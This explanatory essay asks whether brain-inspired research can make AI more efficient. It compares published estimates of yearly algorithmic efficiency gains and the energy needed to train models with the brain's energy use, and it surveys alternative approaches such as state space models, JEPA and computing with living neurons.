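Anthony Zador and colleagues say that attention, the transformer's method of comparing tokens, drew loosely on attention in the brain. The link is weak, because a transformer scores every pair of tokens, while a person chooses what to concentrate on. The calculation also multiplies two sets of activity together, which would be awkward for neurons. In a podcast published by The Transmitter (2024), Zador, a leading advocate of using neuroscience in AI, called transformers almost a counterexample to neuroscience's successes in the field.

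The Transmitter essay also questions the value of brain maps. Engineers know every weight in ChatGPT but still lack a deep understanding of how it works. They can also change any weight and run the model again, which no neuroscientist can do with a mapped piece of cortex.

### What sixfold gains add up to in five years

AI developers are also improving efficiency quickly without brain research. The usual measure of algorithmic progress is how much less computing a developer needs each year to train a model of a given ability.

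Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's ability, F is the number of operations used to train it, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The constant k shows how much ability improves with more computing. From three families of Meta's Llama models, they estimated k at 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. To keep C the same, a developer could therefore divide F each year by

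e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Over five years, this sixfold annual improvement would compound to a factor of 7,776. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 49,000 megawatt-hours on H100 GPUs, so training an equally capable model would then take about 6.3 megawatt-hours, less than twice the 3.5 a brain uses in 20 years. Even without better chips, ordinary research could nearly close the energy gap in training by the time Flourish expects its breakthrough.

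The estimate is very uncertain, however. The three Llama families gave central values of 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold improvement a year, and the full range ran from no improvement to 50-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives twofold to sixfold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold. That estimate includes improvements made after the main training stage, and follows the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing.

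| Yearly gain | Gain over five years | Energy for an equally capable model | Compared with a brain over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 32 times | 1,500 MWh | 440 times as much |
| 3 times | 243 times | 200 MWh | 58 times as much |
| 6 times | 7,776 times | 6.3 MWh | 1.8 times as much |
| 16 times | About 1 million times | 0.05 MWh | About 1% as much |

These figures are for training, and the computation needed to run the model would fall more slowly. If developers cut a model's size and its training data by the same proportion, a 7,776-fold reduction in training computation would make the model about 88 times smaller (the square root of 7,776). On that assumption, the operations needed per token would fall twelvefold in under three years if training efficiency improved sixfold each year, or in about seven years if it doubled each year.

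Developers' own accounts also suggest rapid progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves").

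Progress may be speeding up. OpenAI has published how well its models predict text from its own collection of code after pretraining, the main stage of training on large amounts of data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the models' error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The error also depends on how much data and computing OpenAI used, so this doesn't show that algorithms improved seven times faster.

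### Why the gains may slow down

The sixfold annual gain can't continue indefinitely. After ten years, it would compound to a gain of about 60 million times, and one H100 could train the equivalent of a 10²⁶-operation model in about 70 minutes. In that time, the H100 could train a model with 100 million parameters on fewer than 3 billion tokens, about 1/5,000 of Llama 3's training text. Whatever the algorithm, a model can't learn facts that are missing from its training text, so the need for knowledge should eventually limit the gains.

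Some of the past gains also depended on growing computing budgets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested widely used improvements one at a time in small models. Most reduced the computing needed by less than half. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain because they partly overlapped.

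Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that many language researchers used before. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a fairly high level of error and 29 times as much to reach a lower level, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. When they extended this trend to the computing budgets of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, or nearly three-quarters of the total on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters.

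If this is right, efficiency gains will slow when companies stop increasing their computing budgets. One new architecture mattered more than many small improvements, so it is reasonable for Flourish to look for another. But a small company might test a promising design on small models and see little benefit. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a technique cuts the computing needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵.

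Better data has been another large source of progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with combinations of the public data and public designs available in each year from 2019 to 2025. In runs of 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or just under twice as efficient each year.

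Developers can filter a fixed supply of text only a limited number of times, so progress could stall if artificial text is a poor substitute. Patel and Han have no particular reason to expect this, and they think better data may matter less for large models. Their result also suggests a possible opportunity for Flourish, because a design that learned more from each word would be especially valuable if good text became scarce.

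### The case for studying brains again

The best argument for Flourish is that the brain already does what the company wants, on about 20 watts. Zador and colleagues use this to argue for large investments in research that combines neuroscience and AI. However, the fact that living tissue can do this does not prove that a chip can do it at 50 watts.

The data are also much better now. Hubel and Wiesel recorded neurons one at a time, whereas the MICrONS researchers recorded tens of thousands and then mapped the synapses in the same tissue. Past failures are weak evidence of what researchers could do with such data. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) points to the brain's many cell types as another possible source of improvements. Most artificial networks use the same simple unit throughout.

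A neuroscience lab might also find methods that other AI companies would not try. Most leading companies train transformers with backpropagation on GPUs, so they have little reason to explore designs that run badly on those chips. In 2020 Sara Hooker, then at Google, used the term "hardware lottery" to describe how an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware rather than because it is the best idea.

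One specific candidate is credit assignment, working out which earlier event or connection caused a later result. To train a recurrent network with backpropagation over 1,000 steps, a computer normally has to store the activity at every step and then work backwards. The brain does not appear to keep such a record. Zador and colleagues think that learning how it assigns credit could make recurrent AI much more efficient. This would be a clearer goal for Flourish than searching for the brain's "core algorithm", and researchers could test each proposed answer on existing computers.

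Their call has 27 authors, including Hawkins, LeCun and Andreas Tolias, one of the leaders of MICrONS. Many of them would benefit from more funding for the field. Some of the paper's claims are also out of date. In 2023 it said that LLMs struggled with causal reasoning and common sense, but newer LLMs have improved greatly at both without a new theory of the brain. The paper proposes measuring progress by whether an AI animal with a body behaves like the real one, instead of by language. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. Flourish has not announced any plan to work on bodies or robots.

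Adam Marblestone runs Convergent Research, which helped launch E11 Bio. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he says he thinks the brain's main advantage is its reward functions, the built-in signals that guide what an animal learns. Many of these signals come from regions beneath the cortex. If he is right, even perfect maps of cortical columns would miss an essential part of how the brain learns.

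The possible benefits may also take longer than investors want. In *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), David Sussillo discussed the relationship between the fields with The Transmitter. The magazine's introduction suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still offer AI new insights in the long term. Sussillo has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta, and he and Reardon co-wrote a paper on the CTRL-Labs wristband.

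### Other routes to new architectures

State space models, which Cartesia is developing, bring back the running memory of recurrent networks without a theory of the cortex. SiliconANGLE traces their mathematics to space navigation. In the simplest version, the model updates a memory h with each new input x:

h ← a × h + b × x

If a is 0.9, an input keeps 35% of its strength after ten steps and 0.5% after fifty. Newer versions, such as Mamba, vary a and b with the input, so they can keep important words and let others fade. The memory has a fixed size, as in Titans and Hope, so it saves energy in long conversations but can lose exact details. Developers can already train and test these models on GPUs, so Flourish will have to show that its memory system does better.

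Meta's JEPA, or joint embedding predictive architecture, changes what a model predicts. A model that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess details such as the position of every leaf on a tree. JEPA uses an encoder E to turn the visible and hidden parts of a scene into shorter descriptions, and a predictor P then tries to reduce

error = (P(E(visible part)) − E(hidden part))²

The model can therefore ignore unpredictable details. Training needs a safeguard, because an encoder that gave every scene the same description would reduce the error to zero without learning anything.

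LeCun, who proposed JEPA while at Meta, took some inspiration from how animals and infants learn about the world. In 2025, Meta trained a version called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robots. Robot arms using it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. The model needed little data from robots, but it had been trained on far more video than a child could see while growing up.

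Some companies use living neurons directly. In 2022, researchers led by the Australian company Cortical Labs connected about 800,000 human or mouse neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrical signals gave the neurons the ball's position, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. The rallies grew longer with practice but remained short.

The Biological Computing Co. in the US has an approach closer to Flourish's. According to *Two neurosurgeons just raised $25 million* (Garfinkle, 2026), the company converts images or video into electrical signals, sends them to neurons growing on a grid of electrodes and records the response. It then turns the recorded patterns into software for tasks such as improving and classifying images. Flourish also wants to extract rules from real neurons, but it plans to map their synapses as well, and it has 20 times as much money.

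The company's co-founder Alex Ksendzovsky told Fortune that the brain is "billions of times more efficient" than silicon. Even for training, the difference is closer to 14,000-fold, and a busy GPU already uses less energy per word of text than a brain does. The company hopes to include living neurons in working computers within five to ten years. Any estimate of the energy saved would have to include the energy used by the equipment that keeps the cells alive.
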